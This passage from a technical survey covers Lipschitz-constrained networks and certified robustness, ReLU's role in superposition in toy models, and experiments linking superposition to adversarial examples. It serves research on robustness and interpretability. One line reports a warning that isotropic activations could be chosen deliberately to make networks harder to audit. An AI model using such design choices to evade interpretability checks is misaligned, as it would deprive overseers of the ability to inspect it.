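Anil and colleagues saw the same conflict in practice. When they trained networks on MNIST with a Lipschitz limit of 10, the ReLU network's actual constant was closer to 8. Under tight limits, up to about 10% of its neurons stayed on for every input and therefore acted linearly.

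### What sorting preserves

Their alternative, GroupSort, divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin:

$$\text{MaxMin}(a,b)=(\max(a,b),\ \min(a,b)).$$

Sorting only reorders values, so a gradient of (3, 4) passes back through it as (3, 4) or (4, 3) and keeps its length of 5. Like k-winners-take-all, MaxMin compares neurons with each other, but its output doesn't jump when two values change rank, because they are equal when they swap.

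MaxMin maps $(x,-x)$ to $(|x|,-|x|)$, and a network can use this to compute the absolute value exactly within the norm limit. The first layer computes $(x/\sqrt2,\,-x/\sqrt2)$, MaxMin sorts this into $(|x|/\sqrt2,\,-|x|/\sqrt2)$, and output weights of $1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$ return $|x|$ with its full slope.

In a harder test, Anil and colleagues trained three-layer networks to reproduce cone-shaped functions with slope 1, where a perfect score was 1. With 128 input dimensions, ReLU scored 0.51 and MaxMin scored 0.87. With 512 dimensions, ReLU scored 0.46 and MaxMin scored 0.72. Sorting the entire layer scored 1.00 in both cases, but Anil and colleagues found it was often harder to train.

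Anil and colleagues also proved that GroupSort networks with groups of two are universal approximators, meaning that on any closed and bounded set of inputs they can come as close as desired to any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. The main step is to run networks for two functions $f$ and $g$ side by side and sort their outputs, which gives $\max(f,g)$ and $\min(f,g)$. The result then follows from a variant of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. However, the proof limits the sum of absolute weights in each row, while the Euclidean certificate uses singular values. Placing two matrices side by side in this way can push the largest singular value above 1. Anil and colleagues left the Euclidean case open, though they found no function that such networks failed to approximate.

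ReLU's weakness also depends on the architecture around it. A residual layer adds its input to its output, and with suitable weights it can compute

$$x-2\,\text{ReLU}(x)=-|x|,$$

which keeps the full slope. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves universal approximation for 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU.

The strongest recent design, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), applies the absolute value to three quarters of a layer's values and leaves the rest unchanged. The theorem against ReLU doesn't apply because the absolute value falls as well as rises. Applying it to half the values is equivalent to MaxMin up to a rotation. On CIFAR-10, the three-quarters version certified 73.2% of images at the smallest radius usually tested, compared with 72.7% for MaxMin. Both functions preserve gradient length, and choosing between them made little difference.

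### Certified accuracy since 2021

Certified accuracy at a limit $\varepsilon$ is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least $\varepsilon$. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, whereas an attack gives an upper bound. Researchers usually report it on CIFAR-10 for Euclidean limits of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. Hu and colleagues collected these results:

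| Year | Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Cayley Large | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| 2022 | AOL Large | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| 2023 | SLL X-Large | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| 2024 | LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
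| 2025 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 2026 | LipNeXt with generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Progress has been uneven. Among the networks trained without extra data, AOL, from 2022, still has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255 but also the lowest clean accuracy. Much of the improvement in the last row comes from training on artificially generated images. BRONet trained on such images reaches 54.5% certified accuracy at 108/255, only 1.3 points below LipNeXt. Without them, a further increase in LipNeXt's size raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, another case of robust overfitting.

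Certifying robustness is much harder on ImageNet. In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) still described the best results as limited to small images such as those in CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet result is now 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, from a LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters. A second model, trained for the much larger radius of 1, reached 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 14.2% for the earlier LiResNet. The guarantee comes with lower clean accuracy. The first model reaches 57.0%, while an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a far smaller network, reaches 76.8%.

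Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, who designed BRONet, also attacked a smaller version of it with AutoAttack. The true robust accuracy lies between the two figures in each row:

| Euclidean limit | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% |
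| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% |

At the largest limit, certified accuracy is 22 points lower than accuracy under attack. Much of this gap is probably due to the certificate's assumption that the margin shrinks at the fastest permitted rate in every direction.

BRONet compares less favourably with adversarial training at the usual limit of 8/255 per colour value, for which it was not designed. AutoAttack reduced the larger BRONet's accuracy to 21.0% at this limit, while the strongest adversarially trained network discussed above keeps 73.71%. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing each by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74, about four times the largest limit in the table. Methods that do certify at 8/255 per value reach only about 35% certified accuracy, with clean accuracy around 50%. Adversarial training currently gives much higher measured robustness at this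 limit, but no guarantee.

Randomized smoothing is the main alternative for certifying Euclidean robustness. It classifies many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common prediction, so it works with any activation function. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024) reports that this takes up to 100,000 evaluations per input. The guarantee also holds only with high probability.

### ReLU and exact verification

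ReLU has an advantage for proving robustness after training. Once a verifier fixes which ReLU neurons are on and which are off, the network is linear, and standard solvers can check whether any permitted perturbation changes the prediction. Checking every on–off pattern determines exactly whether the network is robust to those perturbations. This method doesn't work for a smooth function such as GELU, which doesn't divide into a finite number of linear pieces.

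Tsuzuku and colleagues noted that a popular group of early verifiers worked only on small ReLU networks. Twenty neurons that can each be on or off allow about a million patterns, and Brau and colleagues describe exact verification as NP-complete. Many current verifiers therefore replace each neuron with a looser approximation, which is faster but can leave it undecided whether the network is robust.

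### What the guarantee leaves out

A certificate guarantees that a network's answer is stable within a given radius, but the answer can still be wrong. If the network confidently mistakes a cat for a dog, the certificate may guarantee that it labels every nearby image a dog too.

The certified distances are also small compared with many changes that images undergo outside the benchmark. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a change of 108/255 alters each colour value by less than two of its 255 steps. Turning a single black pixel white moves the image by $\sqrt3$, or about 1.73, which exceeds even the ImageNet limit of 1. Rotating an object, changing the lighting or covering part of a road sign can move an image much further without changing its meaning. The guarantee doesn't cover such changes unless they fall within the radius.

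The guarantee holds only if the software computes the radius correctly. A common method for estimating a matrix's largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early makes the radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz-based method. GloRo's software certified the auditors' model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a limit of 1.58, but the auditors found more adversarial examples within that limit than the certificate allowed. Rounding is also a risk, for example in LipNeXt, which trains with low-precision numbers and approximate updates that it corrects once per pass through the data.

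A more basic obstacle for transformers is that standard attention is not Lipschitz. It multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input, so its slope can grow without limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. For text, researchers have certified other models against a limited number of edits, a more natural measure of change than Euclidean distance. But someone trying to get a harmful answer from a language model can rephrase the whole request, which takes more edits than these certificates cover.

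Small-norm robustness is therefore a narrow part of what safety requires. It matters most where an attacker can slightly alter a sensor's signal, as with a car's camera or a medical scanner. In those cases, a proof can rule out every successful attack within a given radius, which attack-based tests cannot do. Small-norm robustness doesn't help with unfamiliar situations or with inputs that an attacker can write from scratch.

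## Toy models in which ReLU makes superposition possible

The activation function also affects interpretability, because it influences how many features a network can store in a layer. Superposition helps only if the network can remove most of the interference between features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that a single ReLU is enough to do this in networks small enough to analyse completely.

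### Squeezing features through a narrow layer

The toy model receives a list $x$ of $n$ features, which the researchers generate themselves and therefore know exactly. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix $W$ squeezes the features into $m$ dimensions, $h=Wx$, and the network rebuilds them with the same matrix transposed, a bias and a ReLU:

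$$x'=\text{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b).$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$. The off-diagonal entries of $W^\top W$ are the dot products between different features' directions, so they measure interference. Training minimises the average of $\sum_iI_i(x_i-x'_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$.

Elhage and colleagues compared this model with a linear version that has no ReLU. With 20 features and 5 dimensions, the linear model kept the five most important features and dropped the rest, regardless of how sparse the features were. The ReLU model did the same when every feature was always active. As sparsity rose, it stored more features than it had dimensions, and the less important features were the first to share dimensions.

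### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, is on with probability $p$ independently of the other, and there is no bias. The network can store both with opposite signs, $W=(1,-1)$. Then $h=x_1-x_2$, and the readout before the ReLU is $(h,-h)$:

| Features | Probability | $h$ | Output without ReLU | Squared error | Output with ReLU | Squared error |
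|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | $(1-p)^2$ | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | $p(1-p)$ | 1 | (1, −1) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | $p(1-p)$ | −1 | (−1, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | $p^2$ | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 | (0, 0) | 2 |

With ReLU, the network makes an error only when both features are on, so the expected squared error is $2p^2$. Without ReLU, it is $2p(1-p)+2p^2=2p$. If the whole dimension instead goes to one feature, $W=(1,0)$, the expected squared error is $p$, because the network fails to reconstruct the other feature whenever it is on.

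Sharing a dimension therefore gives a lower loss than using a dedicated one when $2p^2<p$, that is, when $p$ is below one half. At $p=0.1$, the loss is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 with a dedicated dimension. Without ReLU, the loss with sharing is 0.2 at the same $p$, and sharing is never better than a dedicated dimension. Smaller weights reduce the linear model's loss to $p+p^2$ at best, which is still more than $p$.

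Elhage and colleagues missed a third arrangement. In a comment published with their paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature model exactly and found that both weights can be close to $1/\sqrt2$ with the same sign. For on-off features, the output is then (½, ½) when either feature is on and (1, 1) when both are. The expected loss is $p(1-p)$, which is lower than with a dedicated dimension. Sharing with opposite signs gives a lower loss only when $p$ is below one third. But when only one feature is on, the output is the same whichever it is, so the network has stored the sum of the features instead of two separate features.

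Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and the importance of the second feature, training ten models at each setting. As these values changed, the trained models mostly switched abruptly between using the dimension for only the first feature, for both, and for only the second. They call this a phase change, though McGrath's solution shows that the weights change smoothly in part of the range.

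### Larger numbers of features

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were dense, the network stored only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

The pentagon needs the bias as well as the ReLU. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.309, while non-neighbouring directions have a dot product of −0.809. If only one feature is on, the ReLU removes the negative false readings for the two non-neighbouring features but leaves the positive ones for the two neighbours. The network can lengthen every direction so that the active feature has a reading of 1.447 and its neighbours 0.447. A bias of −0.447 then brings these readings to 1 and 0.

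This works perfectly only when one feature is active at a time. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved how many on-off features can be active together before the same readout fails to identify them. With $n$ features in $d$ dimensions and well-spread directions, the readout almost always succeeds if features are active at random and the average number active is at most of order $d/\log n$. If the readout must succeed for every combination of active features, the limit is of order $\sqrt d$ for the most evenly spaced directions.

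The gap arises because two well-spread directions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt d$. Random interference from $k$ features partly cancels, leaving a total of about $\sqrt{k/d}$, but in the worst case it all has the same sign and adds up to $k/\sqrt d$. With 4,096 dimensions and a million features, the limit on $k$ is about 300 for random interference and 64 for the worst case, ignoring constant factors. An attacker can look for the worst combination. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) use this weakness to attack the toy model.

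Several outside researchers, including members of OpenAI's alignment team, replicated the basic results, but it is less certain how much carries over to real networks. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition itself to generalize, but suspect that the neat polygons are partly specific to the toy model.

### A ReLU in the hidden layer

The hidden layer of the basic model has no activation function, so its axes are arbitrary and it isn't meaningful to call one of its neurons monosemantic. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer, $h=\text{ReLU}(Wx)$, which creates a privileged basis. At each sparsity level, they trained 1,000 networks with ten features and five neurons and examined the one with the lowest loss.

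Features now aligned with neurons, and when features were dense, each neuron represented only one. As sparsity rose, neurons began to represent two or more features, and at intermediate sparsity the same network contained both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. A privileged basis therefore encourages features to align with neurons, but does not preserve that alignment once sharing neurons between features lowers the loss.

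A weakness of this model is that copying features doesn't require a hidden ReLU. A network with a hidden bias shifts all its neurons into the positive range, where ReLU is linear. Elhage and colleagues therefore set a task that needs the nonlinearity, computing the absolute value of features between −1 and 1. Without superposition, this takes two ReLU neurons per feature, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features.

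Elhage and colleagues gave the network 100 features. Each neuron again represented one feature when features were dense and several when they were sparse, so superposition can support computation as well as storage. At intermediate sparsity, many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for others. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations come from its main feature, so a researcher who looked only at those would wrongly call it monosemantic. They note that researchers have seen the same pattern in language models.

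In one network that computed the absolute value of each feature, two features shared a neuron in a way that made the interference fall almost entirely on one of them. Suppose the neuron has input weights of 2 and −½ for the two features and output weights of ½ and 2. If the first feature is 1, the neuron's value is 2, which gives the correct output of 1 for the first feature but a false output of 4 for the second. If the second feature is −1, the neuron's value is ½, which gives the correct output of 1 for the second feature and a false output of only ¼ for the first. Another neuron pushes the second feature's output below zero whenever the first feature interferes with it, and the output ReLU then sets that negative value to zero.

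Training also influences which arrangement a network reaches. In another comment on the paper, Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer report that they made similar toy models monosemantic by changing the initial weights and the training method.

### Replacing the output ReLU

To remove interference, the output function has to be nearly flat around the value that means "absent". ReLU meets this condition because it returns 0 for every negative input. By contrast, tanh is flat only near −1 and 1 and is steepest at 0, so it passes small interference on almost unchanged. The two-feature example shows the effect. The following figures keep the weights at 1 and −1, without a bias, and use the same function for the dedicated dimension:

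| Output function | Output when only the first feature is on | Sharing beats a dedicated dimension when |
|---|---|---|
| None (linear) | (1, −1) | never |
| ReLU | (1, 0) | $p<0.50$ |
| GELU | (0.84, −0.16) | $p<0.49$ |
| SiLU | (0.73, −0.27) | $p<0.46$ |
| tanh | (0.76, −0.76) | never |

Like the linear model, tanh does no better than $p+p^2$, whatever the size of the weights. A sigmoid does allow sharing if it has a bias. With $W=(\sqrt{10},-\sqrt{10})$ and a bias of −5, when only one feature is on, its output is 0.993 and the other feature's output is practically zero.

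An informal survey posted on an online forum tested 26 other activation functions in the published toy-model code. The author reported that tanh left very little superposition, while sigmoid spread it quickly to many unimportant features. GELU and SiLU behaved roughly like smoother versions of ReLU. These results fit the calculation, but they are weak evidence because the author made no predictions beforehand, judged most of the results from plots and suspected that the sigmoid result might be due to a bug. The write-up also describes GELU as having less superposition than ReLU, but elsewhere lists it among the functions with the most. Loss differed little between the functions, so the survey does not show that those with less superposition had much higher loss.

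Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also found that the boundaries between ignoring a feature, having it share a dimension and giving it its own dimension looked quite different for different activation functions. Its follow-up, *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), shows that the data matter too. In its slightly different toy model, features share dimensions only if their kurtosis exceeds 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis measures how much of a variable's spread comes from rare large values. A feature that is usually 0 and otherwise 1 or −1 with equal chance has a kurtosis of $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability that it is on, so it would share dimensions only if $p$ were below one third.

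### Different functions, different solutions

The choice of activation function can also change how a network solves a task. Researchers often study small networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) found that networks with ReLU, GELU, SiLU or a quadratic function learned the same wave-based algorithm, but tanh networks did not. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), tanh networks performed poorly on sums they had not seen in training.

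The second paper explains this by the lack of a squared term in tanh near zero, where it is approximately $x-x^3/3$. A squared term lets a network multiply two inputs, because $(a+b)^2-(a-b)^2=4ab$. Neither experiment measured superposition.

Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, ran a larger comparison on recurrent networks, which feed their own values back in at each time step. Neuroscientists use these networks to model the brain and often assume that the activation function doesn't affect the solution. Tolmachev and Engel trained networks of 100 neurons with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh on three tasks. They used two designs for each function, one of which required every neuron to be purely excitatory or purely inhibitory. They trained 100 networks of each design to similar performance and analysed the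 best 50.

In the main task, the network receives a motion signal and a colour signal, and a cue indicates which one to judge. Tolmachev and Engel fitted a small, readable circuit to the ten best networks of each design. In ReLU and sigmoid networks, the cue inhibited the neurons that carried the irrelevant signal. In tanh networks, the cue raised those neurons' activity until they saturated and further input hardly changed it.

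The two solutions behave differently when the irrelevant signal is stronger than any in training. Suppose inhibition subtracts 1 from a ReLU neuron's input. A signal of 0.8 then has no effect, but a signal of 2 produces an output of 1. A tanh neuron that the cue has pushed to an input of 3 has an output of 0.995, and a further signal of 2 raises it only to 0.9999. In simulations, strong irrelevant signals biased the choices of ReLU and sigmoid networks but not those of tanh networks. The activation function affected robustness to unfamiliar inputs by influencing which circuit the network learned.

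In tanh networks, most neurons responded similarly and a few were outliers, while neurons' responses in ReLU and sigmoid networks varied more continuously along a few distinct patterns. Tolmachev and Engel cite earlier work in which ReLU networks trained on many tasks developed groups of specialised neurons, and tanh networks developed noticeably fewer. This suggests that ReLU may make single neurons easier to interpret in such networks, but it doesn't show how many features each neuron represents.

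Which networks resembled each other also depended on the task. Sigmoid networks resembled ReLU networks in the main task, but in the other two tasks they were often as different from ReLU networks as from tanh networks. The fitted circuits explained 71% to 81% of the variation in activity in ReLU and sigmoid networks and about 90% in tanh networks.

### Activations that favour no axis

All the functions above act on each value separately and therefore favour the neuron axes. An isotropic activation function treats every direction alike. It changes the length of the vector $x$ but keeps it on the same line:

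$$f(x)=\sigma(\|x\|)\,\frac{x}{\|x\|},\qquad f(Rx)=Rf(x)\ \text{ for every rotation } R.$$

For example, ordinary tanh turns (3, 4) into (0.995, 0.999), which is almost on the diagonal. Isotropic tanh keeps the vector's direction and shortens its length from 5 to nearly 1, giving (0.600, 0.800).

An isotropic output function could not replace ReLU in the two-feature example. When only the first feature is on, the readout is (1, −1), and an isotropic function can only return a multiple of it, $(c,-c)$. The squared error $(1-c)^2+c^2$ is at least ½, so the expected loss from sharing the dimension is at least $p+p^2$, which is never lower than the loss from dedicating the dimension to one feature.

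Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compared ordinary and isotropic tanh in autoencoders, which compress images and rebuild them. The networks differed only in their activation function, and each had 18 neurons in its compressed layer. With ordinary tanh, the images' representations gathered into narrow beams, mostly along the axes or the diagonals between them, while with isotropic tanh they stayed spread out. During training, the number of representations close to a plane through two axes rose from about 2,000 to about 200,000 with ordinary tanh but stayed near 2,000 with isotropic tanh. Leaky ReLU and an isotropic counterpart showed a similar contrast.

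The beams appeared in a layer before any activation function, so the function must have shaped them through training. An earlier paper, *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025), found that when the axes favoured by the function were rotated, the clusters moved with them.

Bird suggests that at least one type of superposition depends on functions that favour particular axes. The evidence for alignment is good in these small networks, but more tentative for superposition. Bird inferred superposition from the angles of beams in plots that combine many planes, and nobody knows the true features of the photographs. Some deeper isotropic networks also formed clusters, though not along the axes, so data can produce clusters even when the function favours no axes.

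Isotropic functions allow another kind of simplification. Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, starts from the fact that any weight matrix can be written as $W_2=R\Lambda Q^\top$, where $R$ and $Q$ are rotations, possibly with reflections, and $\Lambda$ is diagonal. Isotropic functions let $R$ and $Q$ pass through them, so the neighbouring layers can absorb both. Leaving out the biases,

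$$W_3f(W_2f(W_1x))=(W_3R)\,f\big(\Lambda f(Q^\top W_1x)\big).$$

Each neuron in the middle layer now connects to just one neuron in the next layer, with the connections ordered by strength. In tests on image classifiers with a middle layer of 100 neurons, this rewriting changed the outputs by less than 0.001%. Removing the weakest half of the neurons, without retraining, changed the outputs by about 4%. Bird was testing whether the theory worked and did not try to match the accuracy of ordinary networks. The rewriting shows how strongly a layer passes on each direction, but not what the direction means.

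Isotropic functions may make individual features harder to read. Bird warns that many interpretability tools rely on separate clusters, and that someone could deliberately use isotropic functions to make a network harder to audit.

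## Experiments linking superposition to adversarial examples

Interference between features in superposition makes them harder to interpret, and attackers may also be able to exploit it. If so, superposition is partly responsible for both problems, and an architecture with less of it could be both more robust and easier to interpret. Experiments on toy models support this idea, but the evidence from real image classifiers is mixed.

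### How small changes add up

Projecting a layer's values $h$ onto the direction $v_j$ gives the strength of feature $j$ plus interference from the features that overlap with it. If every direction has length 1 and an attacker changes the strength of each feature $i$ by $\delta_i$, the reading changes by

$$\Delta_j=\delta_j+\sum_{i\neq j}\delta_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

Without superposition, the dot products can all be zero, in which case the attacker can change the reading only by changing feature $j$ itself. Superposition lets the attacker change the other features instead, choosing the sign of each change so that all the contributions shift the reading in the same direction.

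For example, 100 evenly spread features in 20 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.2. If the attacker changes the other 99 features by 0.05 each, the reading for feature $j$ changes by 99 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.99, so an absent feature seems to be present at almost full strength. If the signs were random, most of the contributions would cancel, leaving an error of about 0.1. A bias of −0.2 followed by a ReLU would usually remove this random error, but only a fifth of the adversarial error.

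The attacker's advantage depends on how the limit measures the change. If it applies to each feature separately, the attacker can move the reading about 21 times as far as without superposition. If it applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, the largest possible shift is

$$|\Delta_j|\le\varepsilon\sqrt{1+\sum_{i\neq j}(v_j\cdot v_i)^2},$$

which is only about 2.2 times as far.

### Vulnerability in toy models

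Elhage and colleagues tested the link between superposition and adversarial examples in their toy model. The model's inputs are the features themselves, so an attacker can change them directly, here by up to a tenth of the average input length. Gradient descent was a poor attack on very sparse inputs because the ReLU neurons were in their flat region 99% of the time, which masked the gradient. Instead, they calculated the best attack on each feature from the weights and used the most harmful one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

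More training data might not help, since the best solution for sparse data uses superposition even when data are unlimited. In a brief trial, adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminated it only when the perturbations reached 80% of the input's norm, which Elhage and colleagues considered unreasonably large. They were reluctant to guess how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

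Gorton and Lewis, at the interpretability company Goodfire, extended these experiments in August 2025. They trained 30 toy models, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions and a different level of sparsity. Their main attack was weak, adding a little noise to escape the flat regions and then taking a single gradient step. Vulnerability still rose with the number of features per dimension, as it had before. Under the calculated attack, the correlation was about 0.99.

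Vulnerability dipped once during this rise, when the features formed antipodal pairs, in which two features share a dimension and point in opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis did not explain the dip, but suggested that the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as their number. The dip may occur because each feature in a pair interferes with only one other, and the ReLU removes the negative value this produces.

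Varying the sparsity also changes the test inputs, so differences in vulnerability could partly reflect the data. Gorton and Lewis argued that this would hide the effect of superposition, since sparser inputs leave fewer ReLU neurons on for an attack to use. They also avoided the problem by comparing ordinary and adversarial training at the same sparsity. Adversarial training lowered both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In the models they compared in detail, the average interference between features was about twice as large without adversarial training. Many of the adversarially trained models were more robust than their remaining superposition would suggest, so having fewer features per dimension was probably not the only improvement.

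### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues predicted which perturbation an attacker would find. In their synthetic task, the input lists evidence for $k$ classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network compresses the input into $m < k$ dimensions and then computes a score for each class. Because the researchers know the rule, they can recompute the correct answer after an attack. They count the attack as successful only if the network's answer changes and the correct one does not.

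Let $W_e$ be the matrix that compresses the input and $w_c$ the direction from which the network reads the score for class $c$. To change the answer from class $a$ to class $b$, the attacker has to raise $(w_b-w_a)\cdot h$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes this by $(w_b-w_a)\cdot W_e\delta$, so for a given Euclidean length the best choice is

$$\delta\propto W_e^\top(w_b-w_a).$$

The trained networks store and read the evidence for a class along roughly the same direction, so the attack changes the evidence for class $c$ in proportion to $w_c\cdot(w_b-w_a)$.

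Suppose three classes share two dimensions, with $w_1=(1,0)$ and $w_2=(0,1)$. If $w_3=(0.71,0.71)$, the best attack from class 1 to class 2 leaves the evidence for class 3 unchanged. If $w_3=(0.71,-0.71)$, the attack changes the evidence for classes 1, 2 and 3 in the proportions −1, 1 and −1.41, so the largest change is to class 3, which is neither the original answer nor the target.

PGD found perturbations very close to the predicted ones. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random perturbations had a similarity of 0. However, a high similarity is almost guaranteed in a linear network, because the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between the two scores. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a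 survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), similarly notes that the formula doesn't by itself establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

The control experiments are better evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, its class directions became orthogonal and all 1,000 attacks failed. With two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. With five dimensions, it fell from 92.0% for five classes to 33.5% for twenty. Adding classes may also make the task more fragile because the highest totals lie closer together, but it is hard to explain why every attack failed when there was no superposition unless superposition contributes to the vulnerability.

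The theory also helps to explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. The best perturbation depends only on the dot products between directions, so two networks whose directions differ by a rotation share the same best attack. Stevinson and colleagues varied how similar the networks' arrangements were by changing the correlations in the training data:

| Correlations between inputs | Arrangement of directions | Attacks that transferred |
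|---|---|---|
| None | Varied between training runs | 5% |
| Classes correlated in pairs | Partly fixed | 33% |
| Classes correlated with their neighbours in a ring | Almost fixed | 98% |

### Vision transformers with a bottleneck

To test the theory on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which apply the transformer architecture to pieces of an image. They inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores, so the class directions had to overlap. For each successful attack, they compared its effect on the score of every class with the effect that the overlaps predicted. They left out the original and target classes, whose scores would have to change anyway. These are the results for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 2/255 per colour value:

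| Dimensions for 10 classes | Average overlap | Correlation between predicted and actual effects | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlations support the theory that attacks exploit the overlaps when the overlaps are large. The same pattern appeared on three other image datasets and in two other architectures.

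The last column is less favourable. Widening the layer removed four fifths of the overlap but raised robust accuracy by only 2.3 points. Of the images the network classified correctly before the attack, the share it still classified correctly afterwards fell from about 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that vulnerability does not come only from a lack of capacity, since accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose with clean accuracy while robust accuracy stayed low. But the figures also show that overlap between the class directions was not the main reason these networks were vulnerable. The cause could be superposition in earlier layers, which the experiment did not change, or something else.

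Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. An attacker exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest perturbation, so fixing one may only lead them to exploit another.

In a further experiment without the narrow layer, stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and actual effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues warn that ordinary regularization may therefore create vulnerabilities. However, this result concerns the form of the attacks, not how often they succeed. Pang and colleagues found that stronger weight decay substantially increased robust accuracy when combined with adversarial training.

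### Does adversarial training reduce superposition in real networks?

Gorton and Lewis also looked for the effect in ResNet-18 classifiers trained on ImageNet. They could not change superposition directly in a real network, so they compared networks that other researchers had trained against attacks of different sizes. They could not measure superposition directly either, so they trained sparse autoencoders on four stages of each network and used the reconstruction error as a proxy. A layer with more features in superposition should be harder to reconstruct from a fixed number of active features.

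The more robust networks consistently had lower reconstruction errors. Gorton and Lewis knew of no other explanation, but adversarial training might plausibly make a layer's values vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlapped. Shi and colleagues also consider untested confounds a weakness of this proxy. Gorton and Lewis also appear to misstate the widths of the networks' stages, which they give as 256 to 2,048, while those of a standard ResNet-18 range from 64 to 512.

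In another test, PGD attacks raised the average number of active autoencoder features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while the one-step FGSM attack raised it only to 128. This fits the idea that strong attacks activate many interfering features. But an autoencoder may need more features to reconstruct any unfamiliar input, so the increase doesn't show that interference caused the misclassification.

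Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used a different proxy and found that adversarial training can increase superposition. They calculate each autoencoder feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation and define the effective number of features as

$$F=e^{-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i}.$$

Four features with equal shares count as 4. If one feature has 97% of the activation and three others have 1% each, the four count as only about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. In toy models, where the researchers could check this measure against the weights, the correlation was 0.94.

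The effect of adversarial training depended on the task and the size of the network. Training increased the effective number of features up to twofold on two-class tasks but reduced it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Small networks tended to lose features and large ones to gain them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half their effective features, while the number in the deepest layers grew up to fourfold. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks with spare capacity add features as a defence, while networks without it have to drop some.

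This contradicts the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition, but not necessarily the results on ImageNet. A ResNet-18 needs much more of its capacity to distinguish 1,000 classes than to distinguish ten, so the ImageNet network may have had little to spare. A higher feature count also doesn't prove that interference is harmless, because the measure records how evenly activation is spread, not how much the directions overlap. A network could add features and still arrange them so that an attacker gains less from the overlaps.

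### Explanations without superposition

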